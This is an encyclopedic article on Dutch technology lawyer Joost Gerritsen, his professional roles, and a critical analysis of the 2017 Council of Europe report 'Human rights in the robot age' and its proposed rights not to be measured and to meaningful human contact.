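# Joost Gerritsen: Dutch technology lawyer and co-author of "Human rights in the robot age"

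## Gerritsen's career and the institutions he has worked with

Joost Gerritsen is a Dutch attorney who specialises in privacy, robotics and artificial intelligence. Outside the Netherlands, he is probably best known for "Human rights in the robot age" (2017), an expert report he wrote with Rinie van Est for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. The report proposed two new human rights. Dutch readers may also know him as a co-founder of the country's association of AI lawyers, or as a member of a committee that advises public bodies in the northern province of Friesland on data ethics.

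Most of the public record of Gerritsen's career comes from two short profiles. Utrecht University's *Mr. J.B.A. (Joost) Gerritsen* lists his roles, with starting dates from 2010 to 2024. The other profile, which is undated, comes from CPDP, a yearly conference in Brussels on computers, privacy and data protection. Gerritsen seems to have supplied the text for both, so they are decent evidence of the posts he has held but weaker evidence of his standing. A web search found no page on where he studied, who employed him between 2010 and 2016, or any work of his on open data or copyright. The "Mr." before his name suggests that he has a Dutch law degree, since it abbreviates *meester*, the title of a Dutch law graduate.

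### Attorney since 2010, independent since 2016

Gerritsen has been an attorney since 2010. Both profiles use the word "lawyer", and the university's also uses "attorney at law", the usual English for *advocaat*, though people sometimes call him a consultant. Anyone in the Netherlands can work as a legal consultant, even without a law degree, but an *advocaat* must have a law degree, take an oath and be listed on the bar's official roll, from which disciplinary courts can remove them. Clients can speak to an *advocaat* in confidence, and parties in larger civil cases need one to go to court.

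The present system dates in outline from the Advocates Act, which the official gazette, Staatsblad (1952), printed in full. The Act created the Netherlands Bar and required each advocate to register with the court of the district where the advocate kept an office. A later bill added the profession's five core values to the Act. Its explanatory memorandum, which the government published on Officiële bekendmakingen, lists them as independence, partisan representation of the client, competence, integrity and confidentiality. "Partisan" here means that the advocate takes only the client's side.

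These values also shape how the profession handles AI. In *Aanbevelingen AI in de advocatuur* (2025), NOvA, the Dutch bar, advises its members to learn how generative AI works before they use it, and holds them responsible for their final advice, whatever tools they use. The bar also guards its independence from government. When the Dutch government consulted on a bill to carry out the EU's AI Act, NOvA objected that the draft took too little account of the profession's constitutional position in the justice system.

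Since 2016 Gerritsen has practised on his own under the name Legal Beetle, which CPDP describes as his own law firm. He writes, advises and teaches on new technologies and the law. Neither profile names a client or a case. CPDP says the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Council of Europe and UNESCO have picked up his publications, but it does not specify which ones or what the three bodies did with them.

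### The AI lawyers' association, Digibeetle and the Data School

In 2022 Gerritsen and Anton Ekker founded the Vereniging voor AI-Advocaten (VAI-A), an association for attorneys who specialise in AI law. Utrecht University describes it as the only one of its kind in the Netherlands. Ekker is a litigator with a doctorate from the Institute for Information Law in Amsterdam, and he chairs the association, according to CPDP's *Anton Ekker*. Neither of Gerritsen's profiles mentions a seat on the board.

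The term "AI lawyer" can mislead here, because the association is for people who advise and litigate about AI, while the bar's 2025 recommendations concern any attorney who uses it. The bar checks expertise through a register of practice areas. An attorney who registers a principal area must earn ten training credits in it every calendar year, according to the Netherlands Bar's *Template 1 (individual advocate)*. Ekker's registered area is privacy law.

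Gerritsen became chief executive of Digibeetle, an online knowledge platform for legal professionals who work on data and AI, in May 2023. He handles its public relations and sales, and this commercial work is perhaps one reason why people take him for a consultant. He also uses the Digibeetle newsletter to inform data protection professionals about cases pending before the Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg. When a national court is unsure what an EU rule means, it can ask the Court, whose answer then governs how courts in every member state read the rule. A company's lawyer who learns from the newsletter that a question is pending can prepare for either answer.

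Also in 2023, Gerritsen became an affiliate researcher at Utrecht University, where he works with the Data School, a group that studies how data and algorithms affect public life. The university lists him in its department of Media and Performance Studies, not in the law faculty, and does not describe his tasks.

The group's best-known product is Data School's *De Ethische Data Assistent* (2025), or DEDA, a poster with accompanying materials for teams planning a data project. The team writes the values at stake on separate sticky notes before it starts on the questions. According to Data School's *DEDA handbook 4.0* (2026), the aim is to find ethical problems and develop a feeling for values that conflict. The handbook's examples of problems include datasets of doubtful origin, biased models, and conflicts of interest between companies and public institutions. Friesland's water authority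 has used the tool to think through drone inspections of dikes and dunes, according to Digital Government's *Practical insights from using the ethical tool DEDA* (2026). No source connects Gerritsen with the making of DEDA or with that project, though he had dealt with a very similar question in Friesland two years earlier.

### The Frisian data ethics committee

He received that question through the Data-ethyk Kommisje Fryslân (DKF), an independent committee he joined in 2024. Public bodies in Friesland can bring it ethical questions about data and technology. His DKF role is the only one of his posts for which a full sample of the work is public.

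*Beleidsplan invoering verantwoorde data-ethiek* (2023), a policy plan by the municipality of Leeuwarden, the provincial capital, sets out the design of the committee. Part of the background was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters. The plan cites the scandal as a case of well-meant anti-fraud measures that led to discrimination. Under the plan, a project with a high privacy risk first goes through an internal assessment. The municipal executive can then send it to the committee if it has a large effect on public values or needs an outside view.

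The committee replies with a written "reflection". It is not binding, but the executive must put on record any decision to set it aside. Under the plan, each reflection would be published three months later, gradually creating a public register of moral precedents, similar to case law. The committee was to have six members, with seats for AI, philosophy and ethics, sociology and law, plus an expert who would change from case to case. Each member is responsible for the perspective of their own discipline and receives 250 euros per meeting, with at most twelve meetings a year. Gerritsen presumably covers the law, although no source specifies his seat.

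Gemeente Leeuwarden saw an advantage in recruiting committee members from outside its own staff, and the plan bars members from holding other posts or interests that could compromise their independence. But DataFryslân, a cooperative of Frisian public bodies, supplies the chair, and its director appoints the members. In a paper, the province of Friesland (Provincie Fryslân) promotes DataFryslân as a platform for basing policy on data. An organisation with a stake in the use of data therefore picks the people who judge it, though this doesn't show that the committee was lenient with anyone.

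The only case on record with Gerritsen's name is Data-ethyk Kommisje Fryslân's *Dronegebruik in Leeuwarder woonwijken* (2024). Leeuwarden was redeveloping the Heechterp neighbourhood and wanted to reuse as much building material as possible. It proposed filming the outside of the blocks of flats with a drone, which would be cheaper and safer than scaffolding, and turning the footage into a catalogue of materials. Software would blur any people in the footage. An employee of the drone company would then check the blurring, and the company would destroy the original film. Residents would get a letter with the date of the flight and could close their curtains.

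In its reply of 1 July 2024, the committee neither approved nor rejected the flights. It accepted the savings and focused on the residents, whose trust in government was already low. The committee argued that a drone could feel threatening to them even with perfect blurring, and that a human check of the images leaves room for error. It also discussed the idea of writing drone flights into tenancy agreements. Tenants who learn nothing about the alternatives may see such a clause as legal cover for a decision others have already made. The committee asked for a data protection impact assessment (the formal study of privacy risks that EU law requires for high-risk processing), a clear legal basis for the processing, rules for footage that happens to show a crime, and a real say for residents.

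It also compared its own list of values with Leeuwarden's and found that the municipality's lacked proportionality, transparency and trust. It thought at least the first two would be valuable additions. (Leeuwarden's plan does mention openness and trust, but only while explaining other values.) The points about the legal basis, the impact assessment and the tenancy clause are what one would expect from a data protection lawyer, but eight people put their names to the text, and it doesn't show which parts Gerritsen contributed.

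### Which posts he holds in 2026

In March 2026 Utrecht University's staff page still listed all these roles, with no end dates. That page is the only evidence of his current work, and it may be out of date. Its entry on Digibeetle still uses the future tense for duties that were to begin in May 2023, so nobody seems to have revised it since. His place on the Frisian committee is the least certain of these roles. Leeuwarden, the province and DataFryslân had agreed to pay for the first year only. DataFryslân's board was then to decide whether the committee should continue, and no source records the decision.

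### The institutions behind the 2017 report

The Rathenau Instituut, in The Hague, studies how science and technology affect society and informs parliament and the public about it. The Dutch government set it up in 1986 and still funds it, but the institute reaches its own conclusions. It later took the name of Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who had led a government inquiry into the social effects of microelectronics. The municipality of Leeuwarden took most of the values in its data ethics plan from a 2018 Rathenau report. Van Est works at the institute, while Gerritsen probably wrote for it as an outside author. The Dutch version of Utrecht University's *Mr. J.B.A. (Joost) Gerritsen* includes several titles that the institute published between 2020 and 2023, but his list of posts includes none there.

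The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg. Ten states founded it in 1949, and it now has 46 members, including many countries outside the European Union, such as the United Kingdom, Turkey and Ukraine. It is not part of the EU and is easily confused with the European Council, the EU's summit of national leaders. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, which bind only the states that choose to ratify them. It cannot pass laws that apply directly in its member states. Its decisions are made by the Committee of Ministers, in which each member government has a seat.

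The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE) consists of members of the national parliaments, who meet in Strasbourg several times a year. It elects the judges of the European Court of Human Rights but has no legislative power. It can adopt recommendations to the Committee of Ministers, which must reply but is free to decline them. One of the Assembly's committees usually prepares the text, and it may first ask outside experts for a study. Van Est and Gerritsen wrote their study as outside experts, so their proposals would have to pass through the committee and the Assembly before reaching the ministers, who could turn them into a treaty.

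The European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) is the Council of Europe's central treaty. Governments signed it in Rome in 1950, and it took effect in 1953. It protects, among others, the right to life, the right to a fair trial, freedom of expression and, in Article 8, respect for private and family life. A person who has tried the national courts without success can complain to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the losing state. The Court interprets the Convention in light of present-day conditions, so it can apply it to wiretaps and DNA databases that the drafters never considered. The Court hears complaints only against states, so someone with a grievance against the maker of a robot or an app would have to show that the state had failed in a duty to protect them.

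## The 2017 report and how it applied existing human rights to robots and AI

### Commission and authorship

The report originated in a June 2015 motion in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*. Its 24 signatories, 18 of them French, wanted a debate on driverless cars, robot carers and the joining of people with machines. They argued that the Council of Europe had taken the lead on bioethics and should stay watchful here too. The first signatory was Jean-Yves Le Déaut, a French Socialist who headed his parliament's office for assessing technology. That September he became rapporteur, the member who studies a subject for a committee and drafts the text for a vote.

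His committee, which deals with culture, science, education and media, asked the Rathenau Instituut for a background study, and the Assembly paid for it. Van Est and Gerritsen (2017), in *Human rights in the robot age*, thought the institute was probably invited because of its earlier work on how nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science feed into one another. The institute had written on that subject for the Council of Europe's bioethics committee in 2014. The committee also held hearings with a roboticist, a data protection official and UNESCO's head of bioethics, among others, according to Le Déaut (2017) in *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*.

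The research ran from July 2016 to April 2017. Gerritsen went independent in 2016, so this was probably one of his first large projects as Legal Beetle. Van Est presented an earlier version of the report to the committee in December 2016, and the Assembly voted on Le Déaut's recommendation on 28 April 2017. The Rathenau Instituut (2017) edition, published on 11 May according to its catalogue record, reprints the text the Assembly adopted.

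A note at the back of the report describes Gerritsen as a privacy and data lawyer at Legal Beetle. No source explains why the institute chose him or who wrote which part. Le Déaut thanked Van Est and Gerritsen as being "from the Rathenau Institute", but the note places only Van Est and Linda Kool there. The catalogue of EPTA, a network of European technology assessment bodies, lists the work under Van Est and Kool (2017) and omits Gerritsen. This is almost certainly a mistake, since the report's preferred citation names Van Est and Gerritsen, with assistance from Kool.

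Gerritsen and Van Est may not have divided the work neatly into law and technology. Van Est trained in physics and political science, but the pages on liability rely heavily on a book he wrote with Lambèr Royakkers. This section therefore attributes the report's views to both authors.

### Method

Van Est and Gerritsen start from two trends in engineering. "Biology becoming technology" means engineers treat living things as something to design, as in gene editing. "Technology becoming biology" means machines take on properties of living things, such as intelligent behaviour, autonomy or self-repair. The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on biomedicine, already dealt with interventions in the body. Van Est and Gerritsen thought too little attention was paid to machines that stay outside the body but still affect how people think, act and deal with each other.

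"Human rights in the robot age" covers six technologies: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches (devices that measure and steer behaviour), AI for social sorting, AI in the courts, and virtual and augmented reality. Social sorting means dividing people into groups that get different treatment, such as different prices. The selection deliberately includes both pure software and machines with a body, and human control ranges from a person operating the machine to a person having no part in its decisions.

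For each existing right, Van Est and Gerritsen set out the rule, drawing mostly on the ECHR and the case law of the Strasbourg court. They then described how the technologies could help or harm people's enjoyment of the right, and ended with a point for the Council of Europe to clarify. They relied mainly on documents from international organisations, but also used academic literature and much press coverage, and said that their list of problems was incomplete.

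This test is looser than a court's. For a right such as privacy or free expression, the Strasbourg court asks whether someone interfered with it, whether the interference had a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. Van Est and Gerritsen mostly stop after the first question, so their report is best read as a list of legal problems, not as proof that anyone had violated the Convention. Nearly all their examples concern companies, while the Convention binds states.

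The Dutch government raised a different objection in Ollongren (2018), *Rol van de overheid bij digitale dataverwerking en -uitwisseling II*, the interior minister's reply to the institute on behalf of the cabinet. The cabinet did not fully accept that existing law was ill-prepared for big data, robotics and AI. It argued that legislators and judges had room to adapt human rights norms, because these have open wording and apply online as well as offline. It conceded that the law might still need adjusting, and commissioned research into algorithms and human rights. Later developments partly support both sides, since EU legislators have written new rules on many of the issues discussed below, while judges have also interpreted existing rules more broadly.

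### Property

Article 1 of the First Protocol to the ECHR protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. It covers intangible things such as domain names and business goodwill, and obliges states to protect owners against interference by private parties as well as by officials. The duty to protect against private parties makes the article easier to apply to technology companies than most of the Convention.

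Van Est and Gerritsen used the game Pokémon Go to ask whether landowners also own the virtual space that others assign to their land. In 2016 the game's developer placed virtual creatures at real locations without asking the landowners. Residents of New Jersey, Florida and Michigan sued. They argued that the game drew trespassers, and that putting virtual objects on or near their property violated their rights even if nobody set foot on it. The company answered that trespass law covers only physical intrusion. The Hague also sued, over damage to a protected nature area. That case was settled out of court and the American case was settled in 2019, so neither produced a ruling on who owns the virtual space.

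The more pressing problem was that sellers could still control products they had sold. In 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of Orwell's *1984* from its customers' e-readers. A software update stopped Hewlett Packard printers from accepting other firms' ink, and an American tractor maker argued that it still owned the software in tractors farmers had bought. A researcher who had sold his car found he could still control it through the app. Van Est and Gerritsen thought consumer, competition or copyright law might resolve some of these cases. They also proposed a simpler rule based on property: once someone has bought an object, nobody else may interfere with it without the owner's permission, even to update the software.

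The rule is attractive but probably can't achieve all it is meant to. Manufacturers would ask for permission in the terms and conditions, and in their pages on privacy the authors doubt that such consent gives people much control. An owner who refuses a safety update for a car can also endanger other people.

Van Est and Gerritsen were more cautious about data ownership. A study for the European Commission had found no EU or national law that dealt explicitly with it. The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova wanted to give people property rights in their personal data, because companies would otherwise take those rights for themselves. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, replied that personal information is too bound up with a person's identity to be treated like property. If people can sell their data, those with little money may have to give up their privacy to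 get what richer people buy with cash. Van Est and Gerritsen did not choose a side but recommended that the Council of Europe set the boundaries. They also observed that questions about who owns data are often really about who may see and use it.

EU legislators later took much the same view. The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, creates rights of access to data but does not address ownership. A farmer can demand the data a connected tractor generates and have the manufacturer pass it to an independent mechanic. The manufacturer may use the non-personal data only under a contract with the user. These rules do not stop a company from disabling a device it has sold. Newer EU repair rules forbid manufacturers from using software to block repairs without good reason, but they cover only listed goods, such as phones and washing machines, and not cars or tractors.

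### Liability

Van Est and Gerritsen treated compensation for accidents as a human rights matter because the ECHR obliges states to provide an effective remedy, which national liability law often supplies. Their main example was self-driving cars, and they used the scale of the engineering association SAE International, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation).

A level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. If such a car fails to recognise a stationary lorry on a motorway, swerves too late and injures someone in the next lane, the authors say the driver is liable unless he can prove force majeure, which does not usually include a sudden defect in the car. The victim may also have a claim against the manufacturer if the car was defective, or against the road authority if the road was unsafe. The authors considered the law at this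 level fairly clear. The British government had concluded in 2016 that existing driver assistance needed no new legislation.

At level 3 the car drives itself, but the driver must take over when it signals. The victim needs to know whether the car gave that signal, how much time it allowed and what the driver did. The cause may also be a software fault or a roadside system that failed to send a warning. The victim has to prove the cause, although the manufacturer probably holds the evidence. Germany was preparing a law to require black boxes in such cars, which would help, but the authors warned that recording every journey creates a privacy problem.

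(Their account of this level contains a slip. They describe level 3 as hands off the wheel and level 4 as eyes off the road. Under SAE's definitions a level 3 driver may already look away until the car asks for help, which matters a great deal when a court has to decide whether he should have seen the lorry.)

Tesla answered that drivers accept responsibility when they agree to its conditions for Autopilot, which it called a "beta" feature. Van Est and Gerritsen pointed out that the conditions bind only the customer, and that other people on the road never agreed to take part in an experiment. Volvo, by contrast, had promised to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself.

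At level 5 there is no driver to blame. The occupant is like a passenger on a bus, and the manufacturer would be liable even for slight negligence. The authors thought manufacturer responsibility should be the main rule in general, but they formally recommended only that the Council of Europe issue guidelines. They listed several possible models, including liability shared between designer, seller and user, and compulsory insurance backed by a fund. The Council's 1959 treaty on compulsory motor insurance took effect ten years later, but its 1973 treaty on liability for motor accidents never received enough ratifications.

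The EU's new Product Liability Directive solves much of the problem of proof. It covers products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and older cars stay under the 1985 rules. Software, including AI, now counts as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect that its own update introduced. In the level 3 crash, a court could order the manufacturer to disclose its data and presume a defect if the manufacturer refused. The court could also presume a defect where the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely.

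The law is less settled on how to divide blame between driver and manufacturer. The directive covers only defective products, so the driver's liability still depends on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Freedom of expression

Article 10 of the ECHR protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and pass on information without interference by a public authority. Google and Facebook are not public authorities, so this example fits its rule less well than any other in the report. Van Est and Gerritsen still argued that the freedom to receive information is at risk when an algorithm alone decides what people see.

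Their examples show how hard it is to separate the algorithm from the people around it. In 2016 Facebook removed the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. An algorithm had apparently flagged the post, and a human editor then confirmed the removal. The authors also discussed a German bill that would fine social networks up to 50 million euros for failing to remove unlawful posts quickly. Such fines give companies good reason to delete lawful posts too, because it is often unclear where hate speech begins.

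"Human rights in the robot age" cites a 2016 review that found no evidence at that point for strong worries about "filter bubbles", the idea that personalised feeds cut people off from opposing views. It also cites a survey in which about 12% of internet users had social media as their main source of news. The politician Le Déaut told the Assembly that almost half of the people online used Facebook as their leading news source, which is inconsistent with the report's figure.

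The authors asked the Council of Europe to clarify whether the gatekeepers are news editors with the duties of a "public watchdog", and to draw up a blueprint for using their algorithms to support human rights. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, provides part of that blueprint without making platforms editors. Platforms must give users reasons when they remove a post and let them complain. The largest must assess the risks their systems pose to free expression and offer a feed not based on profiling. These duties apply directly to the companies, unlike those in the Convention.

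### Discrimination

The ban on discrimination in Article 14 of the ECHR applies only to the enjoyment of the Convention's other rights. Protocol No. 12 is broader, but it is aimed at public authorities and binds only the states that have ratified it. Neither offers much direct help to a driver who suspects a private insurer of charging too much because of ethnicity.

This was the authors' main example. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in 2017 that some car insurers charged much more in minority neighbourhoods than in other areas with similar accident costs. The industry disputed the findings and said that insurers do not collect data on race. But a formula that does not use race can still disadvantage a group through where its members live. ProPublica did not rule out that the insurers' secret formulas favoured white neighbourhoods by accident. Customers do not have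 the formula or other people's premiums, which they would need to prove discrimination.

Van Est and Gerritsen then found that data protection law only partly filled the gap. The EU's 1995 directive restricted fully automated decisions only if they had legal or similarly significant effects. The rules usually do not apply when a company does not identify the person. People rarely notice that a website has shown them a higher price, so they don't know there is anything to contest. Van Est and Gerritsen also thought that the GDPR, which was about to replace the directive, did not offer a "feasible" right to explanation. They relied on an article by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, who argued that no such right existed. The report is a little unclear on this point, because a few lines later it refers to "the current 'right to explanation'" as if there were one.

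As a remedy, they suggested "algorithmic accountability". Developers would address bias in their data and avoid outputs that harm some groups more than others, and some uses of AI would be ruled out. They also repeated two researchers' claim that using profiling to allocate resources is inherently discriminatory. That seems too strong, since every insurer sorts people into groups and the law prohibits only some ways of doing it. Le Déaut softened the claim to say that such profiling *can* be discriminatory.

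In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the dispute about explanations in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. The explanation must be intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough, and it may help to show how different data would have changed the result. If the company invokes trade secrets, it must show the material to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

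So a right to explanation exists, despite the authors' doubts, but their practical worry has held up better. A driver might learn from an explanation that a postcode raised the premium, but not how the insurer treats other postcodes, which a discrimination claim needs to show. The right also doesn't help someone who doesn't know that an automated decision took place. The same limit applies to the GDPR's right to have a human intervene in such decisions, the remedy Ollongren had stressed.

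The Council of Europe responded in April 2020 with a recommendation to its member states. According to TU Delft's *Council of Europe Recommendations on Human Rights Impacts of Algorithmic Systems* (2020), it urges them to ensure that the design, development and use of algorithmic systems comply with human rights. This is close to what the 2017 report proposed, but it is not binding.

### Fair trial

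Article 6 of the ECHR guarantees a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal. This right applies well to software used in court, because courts are part of the state. Van Est and Gerritsen did not cover predictive policing, since the Council of Europe had already studied it. They asked how software that assists judges might affect impartiality.

"Human rights in the robot age" describes benefits in simple court cases, where software could speed up proceedings and make outcomes more consistent, but also warns of bias. American courts used software to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend, and ProPublica reported in 2016 that it was biased against African Americans. The report adds that the software's real effect might be less clear, and that caution was justified. ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than their white counterparts to have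 received a high-risk score. The developer replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for black and white defendants. Both claims can be true when recorded rates of reoffending differ between the groups, so a court that wants "impartial" software must first decide which kind of error is more important to avoid.

Van Est and Gerritsen drew on the Dutch scholar Van den Hoogen for safeguards, under which the judge stays responsible for the decision and must record any departure from the software's advice. They added that the parties should know that the court uses such a tool and how it affects the outcome. But the duty to record departures may nudge busy judges towards agreeing with the software, because agreeing leaves them less to write down.

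"Human rights in the robot age" also drew on the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who was concerned with "equality of arms", the principle that each side must have a fair chance to present its case. If the police use AI to identify a suspect and nobody in court can check how it did so, the defence cannot properly challenge the result. Hildebrandt therefore wanted such systems to log what they did and why.

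"Human rights in the robot age" recommended a common framework of minimum norms so that the Council of Europe's member states, then 47, would not each invent their own. In December 2018, the Council's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, with principles that include non-discrimination, transparency and user control. The charter is not binding, unlike the EU's AI Act, which classes software that helps judges research or interpret facts and law as high-risk. Providers of such software will have to build in automatic logging and human oversight. These duties have not yet taken effect, and they will not apply in courts in Council of Europe states outside the EU.

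## The two new rights and the convention the report proposed

After reviewing the existing rights, Van Est and Gerritsen proposed two new ones: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, and a right to meaningful human contact. They presented the first as an update of the "right to be let alone" and the second as an extension of the right to respect for family life. They also wanted a new treaty on human rights "in the robot age".

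The report proposes the two rights more firmly in some places than in others. In the preface, the institute's director argues "in favour of" both. The main text calls on the Council of Europe to recognise a right to "onlife anonymity", meaning anonymity in a world where online and offline life have merged. But in their formal recommendations, Van Est and Gerritsen ask the Council only to clarify how far the rights to privacy and family life already imply the new rights. The Council could answer that request by saying that existing law covers everything, which would fall short of what the preface argues for.

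### The right not to be measured, analysed or coached

The argument starts from how common monitoring has become. States collect information to make policy and companies collect it mostly to make money, often from a distance, so people don't notice. Van Est and Gerritsen cited researchers at Georgetown University who found that half of American adults, including innocent ones, were in a police face-recognition database.

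People also have few ways to avoid being tracked. When Dutch consumers worried in 2014 about shops that tracked them through their phones' Wi-Fi signals, two members of the government replied that consumers could switch off their phones. The authors took this to mean that the government ranked tracking above privacy. People could once avoid online tracking by turning off the computer, but that doesn't work against sensors in shops, cars and other people's homes.

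Their next premise is that a company can obey data protection law and still interfere with private life. Article 8 of the ECHR protects a person's autonomy as well as personal information, so using lawfully collected data to steer someone can still violate that article. Some online experiments may also involve no personal data, in which case data protection law does not apply.

E-coaches show why this is hard to judge. A fitness bracelet can increase its wearer's autonomy by helping with something they already want, such as sleeping better. But employers and developers have their own aims. An employer who makes staff wear one learns about their health and can push them towards a certain lifestyle. The developer decides what advice the wearer gets and may profit from the data. In 2016 Norway's consumer council complained that Runkeeper, a fitness app with 33 million users, sent data to third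 parties even when the app was not in use. The Rathenau Instituut had already recommended that developers disclose their persuasive methods and how they earn money.

Online persuasion is harder to notice. Websites show different versions of a page to different visitors and keep the version that gets more people to click, buy or stay. Van Est and Gerritsen compared this to the design of slot machines, which draw gamblers into a trance in which they play simply to keep playing. Their main example was a 2012 experiment on almost 700,000 Facebook users, in which the company and researchers at Cornell University tried to change people's moods through the news feed. The users had not given informed consent, and no ethics committee had properly approved the study. Facebook added "research" to its user agreement four months later. A Dutch psychologist who ran such an experiment could face a complaint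 and lose membership of the professional body. Van Est and Gerritsen thought people deserved the same protection from a company.

The experiment is better evidence of missing consent than of harm. For a week, Facebook held back some of the cheerful or gloomy posts by users' friends, and the users' own posts then changed by about one word in a thousand. But the autonomy objection doesn't depend on the size of the effect.

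The last premise is that governments hold a "mini debate" about each new application, in which national security or the economy usually outweighs privacy. Each loss may look small, but together they gradually dissolve privacy and anonymity. This is perhaps the most interesting part of the argument, and also the least documented. The authors did not count how often privacy lost, and their own sources include some wins for privacy, such as the 2014 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice struck down the directive that made telecom companies retain everyone's communications data. Still, a court that tests one measure at a time will struggle to see a harm that comes only from many measures combined.

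### The right to meaningful human contact

The phrase "meaningful human contact" comes from the debate on weapons. In 2015 hundreds of scientists and other experts called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond "meaningful human control". Van Est and Gerritsen applied the idea to other work. They argued that few people mind if a factory runs without anyone inside, but that human contact is central to raising children and caring for elderly people.

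Despite the borrowed phrase, contact differs from control, which concerns who makes a decision and who answers for it. Contact concerns what the person on the receiving end gets. A nurse who supervises twenty care robots from an office may have them all under control and still leave twenty people without human company.

The comparison with solitary confinement fits better. The authors cited Sharon Shalev's 2008 book on the subject, which argues that isolation takes away most sympathetic social interaction as well as physical contact. They also cited research suggesting that a lack of human contact damages elderly people's physical and mental health, and that care robots cannot make up for it. But solitary confinement is deliberate and almost total, whereas a care home resident with a robot may still have neighbours and visitors. The comparison shows that people need contact, but not how much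 of it a government must guarantee.

Robots can also help. Users of My Spoon, a robot that feeds people who cannot feed themselves, said it had given them back their dignity because they could eat independently and in private. Design details matter, since some elderly South Koreans hated having bowls right in front of their mouths and preferred food on a table. Studies of Paro, a soft robotic seal, suggest that it improves the mood of nursing home residents and gets them talking to each other. The Dutch robot Alice asks people whether they have been in touch with their family lately.

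But a feeding machine that gives people no choice would be degrading, and a robot that reminds someone to take medication might not accept a refusal. Elderly people may mistake a social robot for a real person, even a grandchild, and turn away from their family. The authors also worried that people who get used to undemanding machines would lose the patience they need with other humans.

My Spoon is an awkward example for the proposed right because the benefit to its users was less human contact at mealtimes. A right to human contact therefore has to let people decline it.

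### Objections to the two rights

In March 2018, Ollongren objected on behalf of the Dutch cabinet that existing law already covers the two new rights. She argued that Article 10 of the Dutch constitution and Article 8 of the ECHR already contain the first right. Under the constitution, the government may interfere with private life only if an act of parliament allows it. Against companies, people can rely on the GDPR's rules on consent and its right to information.

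But she was replying to a narrower right than the one in the English report. The Rathenau Instituut's *Mensenrechten in het Robottijdperk*, a Dutch summary, had reworded it as a right not to be "surveilled or secretly influenced", and the cabinet discussed only secret surveillance and influence. This version would not protect an employee whose boss openly requires everyone to wear a fitness tracker.

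Even so, two of the report's own examples support the cabinet. The Dutch data protection authority used existing law against a company that tracked phones in public spaces around shops, and it also ruled that employers may not process health data from employees' wearables. In September 2017 the Strasbourg court went further in *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, holding that Romania had failed to protect a man whose private employer had monitored his messages. Article 8 can therefore apply inside a private company through the state's duty to protect. Existing law is weaker on persuasion that uses no personal data and on consent from people who can't realistically refuse. The EU's AI Act now bans some manipulative AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

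Ollongren was more receptive to the second right. She called human contact a public value with features of a human right, and promised to raise it with the government's scientific advisory council. She thought the GDPR's right to human intervention in automated decisions partly recognised it already. That seems a stretch, since having an official review a decision doesn't give a person company. Mijatović (2019), the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, took a similar view to the cabinet's on the law in general. In *Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights calls for human rights*, she looked at how AI and care robots affect older people and concluded that the existing human rights framework must apply.

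The authors may also have based this right on the wrong part of Article 8. They put the freedom to form relationships under family life, while the Strasbourg court usually treats it as part of private life. The difference matters for an elderly person without relatives, who could hardly claim a violation of family life.

Both rights are also vague. Taken literally, "measured" includes a census and "coached" includes a teacher. Van Est and Gerritsen acknowledged that states need information for their policies, and they explained this right more narrowly than its name suggests. They said people should be able to decide whether to take part in experiments, or in activities that observe them and influence their behaviour by technological means. This amounts to a right to refuse, which would need exceptions, for speed cameras or criminal investigations for instance, and someone would have to weigh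 each exception against privacy. That brings back the case-by-case balancing that was supposed to be the problem. "Meaningful" is vaguer still, and Van Est and Gerritsen left it to the Council of Europe to work out in which contexts and to what extent that right should apply.

It is also unclear who would owe the duty. A robot's manufacturer can hardly supply visitors, so the duty would presumably fall on care providers and the governments that fund them. The Strasbourg court has been reluctant to tell governments how to spend care budgets. In *McDonald v. the United Kingdom* (2014), a London council had replaced a disabled woman's night-time carer with incontinence pads to save money. The Court found a violation only for the period of about a year when the council had breached domestic law. For the later period, it left the choice to the authorities. A person who gets a robot in place of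 a carer would probably fare no better. This suggests that the second right would add something to existing law, and also suggests why governments might not want it.

There seems to be little published debate on the two rights, and a search found no detailed academic critique. The closest thing to outside support is mild and comes from the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems* (2018) suggests considering the "ongoing debate" on a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be "profiled, measured, analysed, coached or nudged". The statement does not name the Rathenau Instituut or PACE, but the wording is too unusual to be a coincidence. Just before that passage, the group counts freedom from technologies that influence personal development as part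 of the existing right to private life, which is closer to the Dutch cabinet's position.

### A convention modelled on Oviedo

Van Est and Gerritsen's main recommendation was that PACE call for a new convention, either on robot ethics or, preferably, on human rights in the age of robots. The convention would set common principles for the internet, robotics, AI, and virtual and augmented reality. They offered their list of recommendations as a first agenda but did not draft any articles.

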